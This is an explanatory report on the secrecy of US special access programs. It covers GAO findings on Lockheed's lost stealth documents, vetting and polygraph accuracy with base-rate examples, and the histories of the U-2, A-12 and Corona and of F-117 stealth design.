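Money is harder to hide because budgets have to add up. An agency can publish a line with an uninformative title, such as "Classified Programs", leave a line out while keeping its cost in the total, or put the money under a misleading title. If a published research budget totals $10 billion and its visible lines come to $8.6 billion, anyone can subtract to find $1.4 billion of secret spending, though not what it buys. If the agency instead puts the $1.4 billion into an existing line for aircraft maintenance, the lines add up to the total. A reader would have to notice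 that maintenance had become oddly expensive, and would also be misled about what it costs.

### Where the controls fail

The Lockheed stealth work combined many of these protections, yet the company lost track of documents. GAO's *Need for DOD Inspections of Special Access Contracts* (1986), which reported the 1,460 document discrepancies described earlier, also looked at why the government's security officer inside the Burbank plant had not caught the problem. He was busy with guards, buildings and people's clearances, and had little experience in information security. DoD officials told the auditors that they had limited resources and had concentrated on major problems.

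Routine checks should have exposed the problem without the officer's help. Lockheed was supposed to check a random tenth of its classified material every 60 days, but most of its document stations were not doing so, and the DoD office did not require regular reports of the results. When the officer asked in February 1986 for the previous 18 months of inventory reports, the company could not produce them. It offered to count everything within a year, and when he demanded faster action, it assigned fewer than three full-time people. Around the same time, some employees took their concerns to a House subcommittee. Once Congress was involved, Lockheed assigned 25 to 30 people to the count.

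The paperwork was also poor. GAO found a report that listed a document as destroyed on a particular day, when the man responsible had only suggested he might have put it in a burn box. Some stations could not find documents and had not reported them missing.

The first count also turned out to be too low. Lockheed doubted that it was complete and began a new inventory in August 1986. According to GAO's *Actions Taken to Improve Lockheed's Special Access Document Accountability* (1987), the new inventory listed 58,643 Secret and Top Secret documents and 4,343 discrepancies, about one for every 13 or 14 documents. Lockheed considered all but 586 resolved. The resident security officer put the unresolved number at 2,192, mainly because he refused to count as resolved 1,461 documents that employees only believed they had accidentally destroyed. His standard seems better, since an employee could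 believe this about a document that had been stolen.

The papers reportedly included blueprints, photographs and films of the stealth fighter, which the press then called the F-19, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. The Pentagon withheld some payments from Lockheed. The Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands* reported that the Pentagon knew of no leak, but that a senior defense official told Congress he could not rule one out.

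Northrop was developing the stealth bomber under special access rules at the same time, and its records were in much better order. GAO found in 1987 that Northrop's system gave accurate information about its classified documents and that both the company and DoD regularly audited it, although investigations of missing items needed improvement. Lockheed's failure was therefore not inevitable in a SAP, and similar failures occurred outside SAPs. GAO (1991) reported that more than 10,000 secret documents were still missing at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in January of that year, which officials there blamed on bad record-keeping rather than theft. These cases are too few to prove that regular inspections made the difference, but Lockheed improved after the inspections began. GAO could properly account for all but three of the 235 entries it tested in Lockheed's new computerized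 system.

The most recent public figures on contractors' security cover ordinary classified contracts, so they do not measure how well SAPs perform. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counted 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency completed 4,634 security reviews of contractors that year. Dividing violations by reviews would not give a violation rate, because contractors reported most of the violations themselves.

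Nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified computer system, and 11.5 percent involved improper storage, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The agency also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities (exploitable weaknesses) on record in September 2025. GAO found that the largest groups concerned faulty procedures, inadequate training and mistakes in deciding or recording who should have access. Agency officials told GAO that for every year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities.

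## Do polygraphs and background checks keep spies out?

Safes and document counts protect a program from outsiders and careless staff, but they would do little to stop Holt if she were working for a foreign government, because she could remember what she read. The government defends against such people mainly by vetting them, which means judging whether to trust them with secrets, both before they get access and while they have it.

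Very few applicants are spies, so investigators mostly look for reasons someone might become one. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a guide for job applicants, lists honesty, discretion, conflicting allegiances and the risk of blackmail among the things officials examine. These are only loosely connected with espionage. Many people with debts or relatives abroad never betray a secret, and someone who spies out of conviction may have a spotless record.

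### Investigations and automated checks

Vetting for a clearance starts with a long questionnaire about the applicant's life. Investigators then compare the answers with credit reports and government files and, for the higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. The Department of Defense requires at least a Secret-level background investigation before someone joins a Secret SAP, and the deeper Top Secret investigation for a Top Secret SAP. The SAP's own pre-screening questionnaire updates this information, since its answers must be less than a year old, but a spy can lie on it.

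Continuous vetting has replaced most of the old reinvestigations, which were often five years or more apart. It combines automated record checks with information from the person's agency, and investigators follow up when something turns up, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, expects to move people in national security jobs to a fuller version in fiscal year 2028. In its main report for the same quarter, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

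A security officer can now learn of an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. But record checks miss anything that leaves no record, and they eventually stop after someone leaves classified work. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer on the stealth bomber, sold what he knew years after leaving Northrop.

### The polygraph rules for SAPs

People with SAP access are subject to two kinds of polygraph test. A counterintelligence test covers subjects such as espionage, sabotage and secret contact with foreign governments. An issue-based test is meant to resolve a specific doubt about someone's access. The Department of Defense suspends the access of anyone who refuses a test, but does not allow a counterintelligence test to be the only basis for granting or denying access. Only the Deputy Secretary can make taking a polygraph a condition of joining a program, and the program must then test every candidate.

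An examiner's opinion that Holt lied could still lead to further questions, and officials could use anything she admitted. If they suspended her access, they would have to give her a written reason, as far as security allowed, and she could ask them to reconsider.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records bodily changes such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. No bodily reaction is specific to lying (Defense One, 2025), and an honest person may sweat from fear or anger.

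The fullest official review of the evidence is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, carried it out after the Department of Energy began giving polygraph tests to staff at its nuclear laboratories. The reviewers estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which the researchers knew who was guilty. They concluded that, for people not trained to beat the test, the polygraph could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

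The National Research Council measured accuracy as the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median score in the laboratory studies was 0.86, but the council thought real tests were almost certainly less accurate. Laboratory volunteers risk much less by failing than real employees, who may lose their careers.

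Screening is even harder because the examiner has no specific incident to ask about. An honest engineer who once said slightly too much at a conference may react strongly to "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" even when she answers with what she believes is the truth.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test performs badly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the council thought polygraphs could achieve. Examiners must choose how suspicious a chart has to look before the person fails, and lowering that threshold catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees.

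At the sensitive threshold, 80 percent of the 10 spies and about 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees fail. That is about 1,606 people, of whom 8 are spies. At the strict threshold, 20 percent of the spies and about 0.4 percent of the loyal employees fail, which is 2 spies and about 39 others.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
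| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 8 in 1,606 (0.5%) | 2 in 41 (5%) |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 2 in 8,394 (0.02%) | 8 in 9,959 (0.08%) |

Before the test, any one employee had a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. Passing at the strict threshold lowers that chance only to 0.08 percent, so a pass gives almost no reassurance. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

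The same sum works for any group:

chance that someone who fails is a spy = (spies × share of spies who fail) ÷ (everyone who fails)

If one employee in 100 were a spy, 80 spies and 1,584 loyal employees would fail at the sensitive threshold, and about 20 of every 21 failures would still be false alarms. In the 300-person drone project imagined earlier, about 48 loyal people would fail, although the project has a 74 percent chance of containing no spy. The manager could not remove 48 people without crippling the work, and investigating them all would take months.

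Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they can usually give people who test positive a more accurate second test. The reviewers pointed out that no such test exists for spies. They advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. The Department of Defense's SAP rule is weaker, since it allows a counterintelligence polygraph to be one reason for denying access, as long as it isn't the only one.

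### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and identified Soviet officials who were secretly helping the United States. The Soviet government executed several of them. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. His Soviet contacts had advised him only to sleep well, relax and get along with the examiner. He also paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

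Better financial checks might have exposed Ames, but they would have found little on Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She spied for the Cubans because she opposed American policy, not for money. She had agreed to help them before she joined the agency in 1985, and its first background check missed this. She passed a polygraph in 1994. In 1997 the agency admitted her to a special access program, and the FBI later recovered text from her laptop in which she told the Cubans about it. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, about five years after a colleague had reported suspicions about her.

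These cases prove that a spy can pass, but they can't show how often. In the National Research Council's example, the strict threshold would let a spy through 80 percent of the time, and through two tests 64 percent of the time if the results were independent. The results probably aren't independent, because someone who stays calm once may well do so again. The council found that people could beat the test under some laboratory conditions, and worried that a foreign intelligence service would have the motive and the means to train its agents to do so.

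### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening argue that its main value is in deterring spies, improving employees' behavior, and prompting confessions. Some spies may never apply for a job that requires a polygraph, some employees may behave better because they expect one, and others confess during the interview. The cases of Ames and Montes do not refute this, because people the test deterred would not appear in the history of espionage. The Federation of American Scientists lists work on both sides, including an article in which Vance MacLaren called polygraph screening a "valuable contribution" to national security. Senior scientists at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted in 1999 that polygraph testing at the Department of Energy would probably make the country less secure.

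The council thought polygraph tests probably led to some deterrence and some extra admissions, but it relied on agency reports and indirect scientific evidence, which are weaker than a comparison of similar workplaces with and without the test. Counts of admissions can also mislead, because an agency may record a test as a success when an employee confesses only to taking a document home by mistake.

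Both benefits depend on people believing that the machine works. A fake machine might draw out the same admissions, as long as nobody knew it was fake. But managers may believe in the polygraph too. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence could lead agencies to relax other precautions, and that false alarms could drive skilled people out. On the available evidence, the interview around the polygraph probably has some use, but a pass should count for very little.

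### Research and policy since 2003

The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated the 2003 review in 2019 and concluded that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the earlier conclusions still stood. Defense One describes a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and assessments published in 2019 as similarly skeptical, though Defense One itself goes further than the 2003 review by calling the polygraph more theater than fact. Classified studies could show otherwise, but the 2003 reviewers had no access to any and could not confirm that any existed.

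The Department of Energy responded in 2006 by ending most of its general screening. It kept tests for applicants to certain high-risk jobs and repeated them every five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The department said it could not abolish the tests because Congress had instructed it to write a new polygraph policy. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms but does not make any individual result more accurate.

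The Pentagon has also looked for replacements. Its budget documents for fiscal year 2026 described collecting data on a method that looks for deception in eye movements, but listed no new money for it, according to Biometric Update. Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that critics say AI systems that analyze speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lack scientific support and will compound errors. Any new method would have the same problem as the polygraph, because very few of the people screened are spies. If it caught eight spies in the council's example, it could wrongly fail only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees before most of the people who failed were loyal.

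### Looking for leakers

In 2025 and 2026, officials also used polygraphs to find out who was talking to reporters. The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was doing so, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team began testing people around him the same month. The White House had those tests stopped after one of his advisers complained that he might be tested next, Lamothe and Nakashima reported in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House*.

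A polygraph suits a leak investigation better than general screening, because the examiner can ask a small group of suspects about one event. Suppose 20 people saw a memo and one of them leaked it. At the council's sensitive threshold, the leaker has an 80 percent chance of failing, and about three innocent people will also fail. Roughly one failure in five would be correct, compared with one in 200 in the council's screening example. A failed test might help an investigator decide whom to interview first, but it's poor evidence for firing anyone.

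The Pentagon then considered something much closer to general screening. Draft documents from October 2025 proposed random polygraphs and nondisclosure agreements for more than 5,000 people in the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025). If 5,000 people took the test at the sensitive threshold, about 800 innocent people would fail. A former senior defense official told reporters that there might be "some goodness" in the plan but its real purpose was to frighten people who talked to the press. If so, the planners cared less about the test's accuracy than about making people fear it. In 2026, some of the highest-ranking military officers took polygraphs during an investigation into leaks about weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs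 over leaks of sensitive information*.

### How long vetting takes

For most programs, the more immediate problem with vetting is delay. A contractor's employee now waits 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency figures reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Earlier in fiscal year 2026, the totals were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret (ClearanceJobs, 2026), but those covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the two sets of figures may not be fully comparable.

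The agency has become much faster at investigating. Across the government, its average time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level investigations fell from 157 days to 67 in three quarters, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council's average for all cases was 82 days, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged more than 200 days. For contractors, more than half of the total wait now comes after the investigation, while officials evaluate the findings.

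The backlog of investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018 and had fallen to about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. It has since grown again, partly because continuous vetting produces alerts that investigators must follow up. Those follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The council's main report gives a total backlog of 121,000 at the end of that quarter, while its supplement gives a figure above 152,000. GAO found in December 2025 that 86 percent of the agencies' figures on waiting times were inaccurate, and a third of them were off by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a recruitment site.

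According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work on a preliminary decision. SAPs normally require a final clearance, so a program that needs an uncleared specialist must usually wait for the full process to finish before it can begin its own checks. A manager in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to choose someone who already holds a clearance over a better engineer who doesn't.

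## How did the CIA hide the U-2, the A-12 and the Corona satellites?

The CIA developed two spy planes and, with the Air Force, the first successful spy satellites before the modern rules on special access programs existed. The projects already had most of the features of such a program, including access lists, hidden budgets and cover stories. The government has since released much of their history, so outsiders can compare what officials hid with what the Soviet Union already knew.

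The U-2 was a jet with glider-like wings that photographed the ground from about 70,000 feet, higher than any fighter or missile could reach in 1956. The A-12, code-named OXCART, was meant to replace it by flying higher and at more than three times the speed of sound. The Corona satellites took pictures from orbit and dropped the film to Earth in capsules.

### Paying for the U-2

President Eisenhower approved the U-2 on November 24, 1954, and gave it to the CIA because he feared that military flights over the Soviet Union could start a war. Nine days later, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, asked at a Pentagon meeting who would pay for it, and no one answered, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), a history the agency originally classified Secret. The money came from the CIA's reserve for covert operations.

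A 1949 law allowed the CIA's director to spend money without vouchers, the records that let auditors trace a payment. The agency could therefore hire Lockheed without inviting rival bids, which would have revealed the aircraft to the losing companies. Lockheed could also buy many of its supplies without public bidding. The Air Force diverted engines from its existing orders because a separate contract might have attracted attention.

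Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 airframes, a trainer and spare parts. The CIA had $35 million for the whole project and was willing to spend only $22.5 million of it on airframes. Work began before there was a contract, and in February 1955 Bissell mailed a check for $1.25 million to the home of Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief designer, as Richelson (2013) recounts in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*. The final bill for the 20 aircraft was $18,977,597, including a profit of almost $2 million, according to the fuller copy of the history that the CIA released in 2013. Each aircraft cost under $1 million, but that excluded the engines, which the Air Force supplied, and the cameras, which the CIA budgeted for separately. Lockheed saved money by reusing tools from its F-104 fighter.

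In February 1956 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told two senators about the U-2, and he later told two members of the House. Nobody else in Congress officially knew about it for the next four years. Under the current rules, about twice as many members may be told about a waived special access program.

### Kelly Johnson's rules

Johnson began with 25 engineers, whom he took off other Lockheed projects without telling their supervisors why. His team at the Skunk Works grew to 81 people working 65 hours a week. In April 1955 the CIA planned an organization of 357 people to run and fly the U-2. Of these, 92 would be CIA employees, and the rest would come from the Air Force and the contractors. Only 25 of the 357 would work at headquarters.

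The engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics had trouble with a part, everyone gathered around the drawing and an engineer corrected it in pencil, so design problems usually took hours to fix rather than days or weeks. The aircraft first flew on August 1, 1955, about eight months after work began. According to the CIA's *Area 51 and the Accidental Test Flight* (2015), the test pilot, Tony LeVier, took off by accident during a fast taxi run.

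Johnson later wrote down his methods as 14 rules. The manager should have nearly complete control of the project and report to the president of a division or someone higher. The government and the contractor should each keep a small project office. Johnson wanted the number of people with any connection to the project restricted "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual number, and he wanted outsiders' access strictly controlled. He also wanted as few reports as possible, thorough records of important work, and a monthly cost review with a forecast of the final cost.

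Limiting access protected the secret, but it also meant fewer meetings and fewer people who could demand changes. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the U-2's fast development came from secrecy and how much from having a small team. The rule limiting reports was riskier, because a customer that gives up most written reports has fewer ways to discover that the contractor is in trouble.

### Why Groom Lake?

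The U-2 needed a test site that was remote and already closed to the public. On April 12, 1955, Bissell, Johnson, LeVier and an Air Force colonel flew over Nevada and saw an old wartime airstrip by a dry lake called Groom Lake, next to the government's nuclear test site. LeVier landed on the lakebed instead of the strip, which was lucky because the strip had turned to ankle-deep dust and would probably have flipped the plane.

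Johnson disliked the site at first because it was farther from Lockheed's Burbank plant than he wanted and lay downwind of above-ground nuclear explosions, according to the Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame. He accepted it because the Atomic Energy Commission's security restrictions would help hide the work. Eisenhower approved adding the land to the test site under its map designation, Area 51.

Getting people there without arousing curiosity was harder. The project flew Lockheed's workers in from Burbank on Monday mornings and home on Friday evenings. On November 17, 1955, one of these flights crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, including the project's security officer and four of his staff. It was the deadliest accident in the U-2 program.

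The test flights also led to reports of flying saucers. Airliners then flew no higher than about 20,000 feet, and in the evening their pilots could see a U-2 far above them, still in sunlight. Air Force investigators checked these sightings against the U-2's flight logs but could not tell the witnesses what they had seen. The CIA's historians attribute more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s to the U-2 and the A-12.

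### The weather plane

The U-2 looked odd enough to need an explanation wherever it landed. The CIA arranged for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, to announce in May 1956 that the Air Force's weather service would use a new Lockheed plane to study clouds, winds and cosmic rays at up to 55,000 feet, although the plane could reach 72,000. The first unit went to Britain as the "1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional", because provisional units did not have to report to higher headquarters. Bissell learned that the State Department had told even the British prime minister that one U-2 was in the country, when there were four.

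Bissell's staff also planned what to say if a plane came down in hostile territory. James Killian and Edwin Land, two scientists who had helped persuade Eisenhower to build the U-2, thought the government should in that case admit the overflights and say that it was guarding against surprise attack. Officials set the idea aside and never returned to it, and planned to tell the weather story even if the Soviets captured the pilot.

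### Whom did the U-2's secrecy serve?

The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956. Six days later the Soviet government protested and described the routes of the first two flights. The U.S. government replied that no American military planes had made the flights, which was technically true because the U-2 belonged to a civilian agency.

The CIA's scientific intelligence office had concluded in May that the Soviets would detect the U-2, though it doubted they could track it consistently. The project's leaders still hoped the Soviets would not notice it. Their optimism rested partly on tests with American radars, which were worse than Soviet ones at finding high-altitude targets.

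Still, the secrecy kept some things from the Soviets. Their note described the aircraft as a twin-engine bomber and left out the passes over Moscow and Leningrad, which their radar had missed. They also could not judge the quality of the cameras. But they knew that American planes were crossing their country. CIA analysts found Soviet fighters in some of the U-2's photographs, trying and failing to reach the plane.

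Eisenhower also worried that Americans would learn their government was violating international law. Soviet protests were one thing, he told Dulles in July 1956, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another." The Soviet government had its own reason to keep quiet, because a public complaint would have revealed that its fighters could not stop the flights. Secrecy helped both governments avoid a confrontation and spared the countries that provided bases from having to justify doing so.

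Secrecy also distorted the public argument about Soviet strength. The Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison bombers, and magazines were running articles on whether the United States was falling behind. The July flights photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force extra bombers, but it could not tell the public about the pictures. Even inside the CIA, the security office limited access to a fixed number of posts and kept U-2 information out of the agency's publications. Many American analysts therefore lacked evidence from the flights, even though Soviet radar operators had tracked them.

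The weather story collapsed after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, on May 1, 1960. Officials in Washington assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead. NASA, which had replaced the aeronautics committee, announced that a weather plane had disappeared over Turkey after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Two days after that announcement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the Soviets had Powers alive and much of the aircraft. The State Department then admitted that a flight had probably taken place but denied that Washington had authorized it. On May 11 Eisenhower took responsibility, and a summit in Paris broke down within days.

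Killian and Land's plan would also have caused a crisis, since the Soviets would still have captured an American spy. But Khrushchev would not have had a public lie to expose.

### The A-12

Eisenhower approved work on a successor to the U-2 in 1958, when nobody could guarantee that satellites would succeed, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents. The CIA chose Lockheed's design the following year, partly because the company had already completed a secret project on time and under budget. Johnson insisted on working the same way again, according to *Archangel*, the CIA's history of the A-12 (Robarge, 2012). The contract of February 1960 was for 12 aircraft, which Lockheed originally quoted at $96.6 million.

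Air friction would heat most of the A-12's skin to more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit, so Lockheed made over 90 percent of the airframe from a titanium alloy. The metal was so scarce that the CIA secretly bought some from the Soviet Union, which had the largest known reserves and was the country the A-12 was meant to spy on. Ben Rich, who worked on the plane's engines, later wrote that the CIA bought the metal through third parties and dummy companies.

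By the mid-1960s nearly 8,000 people were building the A-12 and its Air Force variants, and more than 1,800 lived at the test site. The first A-12 traveled there by road in 1962 in a crate 35 feet wide, and crews took down signs and trimmed trees along the way to let it pass. When a Greyhound bus scraped the crate of a later aircraft, the project quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage so that no insurer or court would ask questions. After an A-12 crashed in 1963, officials told the press it was an F-105 fighter and had witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

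The A-12's cost rose to $136 million by October 1961. The CIA cut its order to 10 aircraft and sent an engineer to Lockheed to monitor the work. By November 1963 the agency had spent $400 million and needed $300 million more to complete the 15 aircraft then on order for it and the Air Force. Robarge attributes much of the program's eventual success to trust between the CIA and Lockheed and to their light paperwork. Yet in 1965, after persistent faults, Johnson blamed about a third of the problems on "bum engineering" and sharply increased supervision. Heat and engine trouble explain much of the overrun. Even so, the A-12 is weaker evidence for Johnson's rules than the U-2, which had an existing engine and borrowed tooling.

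The A-12's speed made it hard to hide. At full speed it needed a turning radius of at least 86 miles, so it flew far outside restricted airspace, and airline crews saw it. The editor of *Aviation Week* let officials know that he had heard about secret work at the Skunk Works and would not let another publication get the story first. The Department of Defense was struggling to explain what the Air Force was spending on its own versions of the plane. Killian and Land opposed any disclosure because it might help the Soviets prepare countermeasures.

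President Johnson announced the aircraft on February 29, 1964. He called it the A-11, the name of a design the CIA had rejected, and described it as a possible interceptor, which was the purpose of one of the Air Force versions. He also said the aircraft were at Edwards Air Force Base in California, although none were there. Crews rushed two there from Groom Lake, and the planes were still so hot on arrival that they set off the hangar's fire sprinklers. The CIA's role remained secret, though many people guessed it.

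The Soviet government learned from the announcement that the United States had an aircraft capable of more than 2,000 miles per hour. Officials already expected that the newest Soviet radar could track it. The CIA could still hide details on the ground, and it kept aircraft indoors when Soviet satellites passed over Groom Lake, the historian Dwayne Day said in Live Science's *Area 51 Declassified*. The A-12 never flew over the Soviet Union. It flew all 29 of its missions from a base in Okinawa before the program ended in 1968.

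### Corona and the Discoverer satellites

Bissell also helped run Corona, which Eisenhower approved in February 1958. The Air Force had been planning a satellite that would return film to earth. It publicly canceled that part of its program, and a small group from the CIA and the Air Force restarted it in secret.

People along the California coast could see the rockets that launched Corona, so the government announced a series of scientific and engineering satellites called Discoverer. The cover story had to explain why the satellites circled over the poles, an orbit that eventually takes a camera over almost the whole earth, and why they dropped capsules for aircraft to catch near Hawaii. Officials said the flights would test equipment and bring back living specimens. To support this story, the project put four mice aboard Discoverer 3 in June 1959, but it failed to reach orbit.

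The first launch attempt under the Discoverer name was in February 1959, and one failure followed another for the next 18 months. Some rockets fell short of orbit, and on other flights the film broke in the vacuum of space or the capsule came down in the wrong place. The capsule from Discoverer 2 probably landed near the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, where searchers never found it. Newspapers reported many of these failures, so Americans knew that the program was going badly but not what it was for.

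On August 11, 1960, the Navy recovered the capsule of Discoverer 13 from the Pacific. It held an American flag and no film, and Eisenhower showed it to the press. A week later, on the day a Soviet court sentenced Powers, an Air Force plane caught the capsule of Discoverer 14 in midair. Its film covered more than 1.6 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights over the country combined, although the pictures were much less sharp.

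The Discoverer cover story probably fooled the American public more than it did Moscow. The Air Force had openly discussed a separate reconnaissance satellite called Samos, and Soviet officials were soon denouncing American spying from space. In 1962 the Soviet Union began flying its own camera satellites under a scientific-sounding name, Kosmos. The United States dropped the Discoverer name that year and stopped explaining the launches. Soviet radar could track the satellites, but secrecy still hid how good the cameras were and which pictures had failed.

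### What the government admitted

| | What the Soviet government knew | What the American public knew | What officials admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | American overflights from July 1956; the aircraft and pilot from May 1960 | A weather plane, until May 1960 | The overflights in May 1960; many details in 1998 and 2013 |
| A-12 | At least the 1964 announcement | A fast "A-11" interceptor from 1964; before that, sightings and rumors | Air Force versions in 1964; hundreds of CIA documents in 2007 |
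| Corona | The launches and orbits, and probably the purpose | A science program until 1962, then unexplained launches | The program and its pictures in 1995 |

President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 satellite images in February 1995, most of them from Corona. The last Corona satellite had flown in 1972, and later satellites had long carried better cameras.

The CIA was slower to acknowledge Area 51, although its 1992 history noted that unclassified maps already showed the site's outline. When Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive reviewed the history in 2002, censors had removed every mention of the name, according to MPR News' *CIA acknowledges Area 51 in declassified documents* (2013). He asked again in 2005, and in 2013 he received a copy with the name and a map restored. Many news outlets treated this as the first official acknowledgment. The Black Vault's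 *Area 51*, a page on a site that collects declassified files, disputes this, citing documents that the site's owner received from the Department of Energy in 2001 and the CIA in 2004.

The government may have stayed silent for so long partly because secret aircraft are still tested at the base. It had also refused to confirm the base's name when former workers sued in the 1990s. But the testing does not explain all the deletions. For Richelson, the British aviation historian Chris Pocock compared the 2013 copy with his own books and found that the books already contained nearly all the newly released information. The CIA was still withholding several paragraphs that Pocock identified as an account of U-2 flights from Norway in 1957, although Norwegian government historians had already described those flights in print.

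## How was the F-117 stealth fighter kept secret until 1988?

After Soviet radar tracked the U-2, the CIA asked Lockheed to make its later aircraft harder to detect by radar. The A-12 reflected much less radar energy than earlier planes, but it still relied mainly on height and speed for protection. The F-117 relied on stealth, the methods used to make an aircraft hard to detect. Although the Air Force called it a fighter, it flew slower than sound, carried no gun and was meant to bomb heavily defended targets at night. The Air Force flew it for more than seven years before admitting that it existed.

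### How a stealth aircraft avoids radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. An object's radar cross section, expressed as an area, measures how strongly it reflects those waves back to the radar. A flat metal panel facing the radar sends a strong echo straight back, like a mirror facing a flashlight. If the panel is tilted, most of the reflection goes in another direction and the radar receives very little. A rounded surface usually has some part that faces the radar and returns an echo.

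Lockheed built the outside of the F-117 from flat panels, or facets. In Rhodes's *Nighthawk Memories* (2008), Denys Overholser, the company mathematician behind the method, said the principle was to use as few panels as possible, tilt them over, and sweep their edges away from the radar. A coating absorbed part of the radar energy that struck the aircraft and turned it into heat. The shape mattered more than the absorbing materials, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

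Distance weakens an echo very quickly. At twice the distance, the radar's beam spreads over four times the area, so only a quarter as much energy strikes the aircraft. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, which leaves a sixteenth. The received echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and the greatest range at which a radar can detect an aircraft is

*R* = *k* × σ^(1/4)

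where σ is the aircraft's radar cross section and *k* depends on the radar's power, antenna and sensitivity. Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter 100 miles away, and the fighter approaches at 600 miles per hour.

| Reduction in the echo | Detection range | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 miles | 10 minutes |
| 10 times | 56 miles | 5.6 minutes |
| 100 times | 32 miles | 3.2 minutes |
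| 1,000 times | 18 miles | 1.8 minutes |

A thousandfold reduction in the radar echo divides the detection range by the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. The radar can still detect the aircraft, but only at close range, which leaves the defenders less than two minutes to react. The area the radar covers shrinks by a factor of about 32, so radars whose coverage used to overlap may now have gaps between them. Halving the echo shortens the range by only 16 percent, so an aircraft needed an enormous reduction before stealth could replace speed and height as its main protection.

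### A Soviet theory in translation

To design such an aircraft, engineers had to predict its radar echo. The usual method, physical optics, worked well for the middle of a flat panel but poorly at its edges, where waves scatter in many directions. Once the panels are tilted away from the radar, their edges produce much of the remaining echo.

Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, had worked out how to calculate the extra electric currents near an edge and add their effect to the total. He published his theory in 1962. The Soviet military neither classified it nor used it, according to Richelson. The U.S. Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated his book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, in 1971, and the National Technical Information Service, which distributes government reports, made the unclassified translation available.

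Overholser read the translation in the mid-1970s and took it to Ben Rich, the new head of the Skunk Works. Rich later called it the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth. Working about 100 hours a week for five weeks, Overholser and his colleagues wrote Echo 1, a computer program that calculated the echo from a set of flat surfaces. It could only calculate in two dimensions, according to DARPA's *Stealth*, so the F-117 has facets instead of smooth curves. Northrop's later B-2 bomber used curves to get the same effect.

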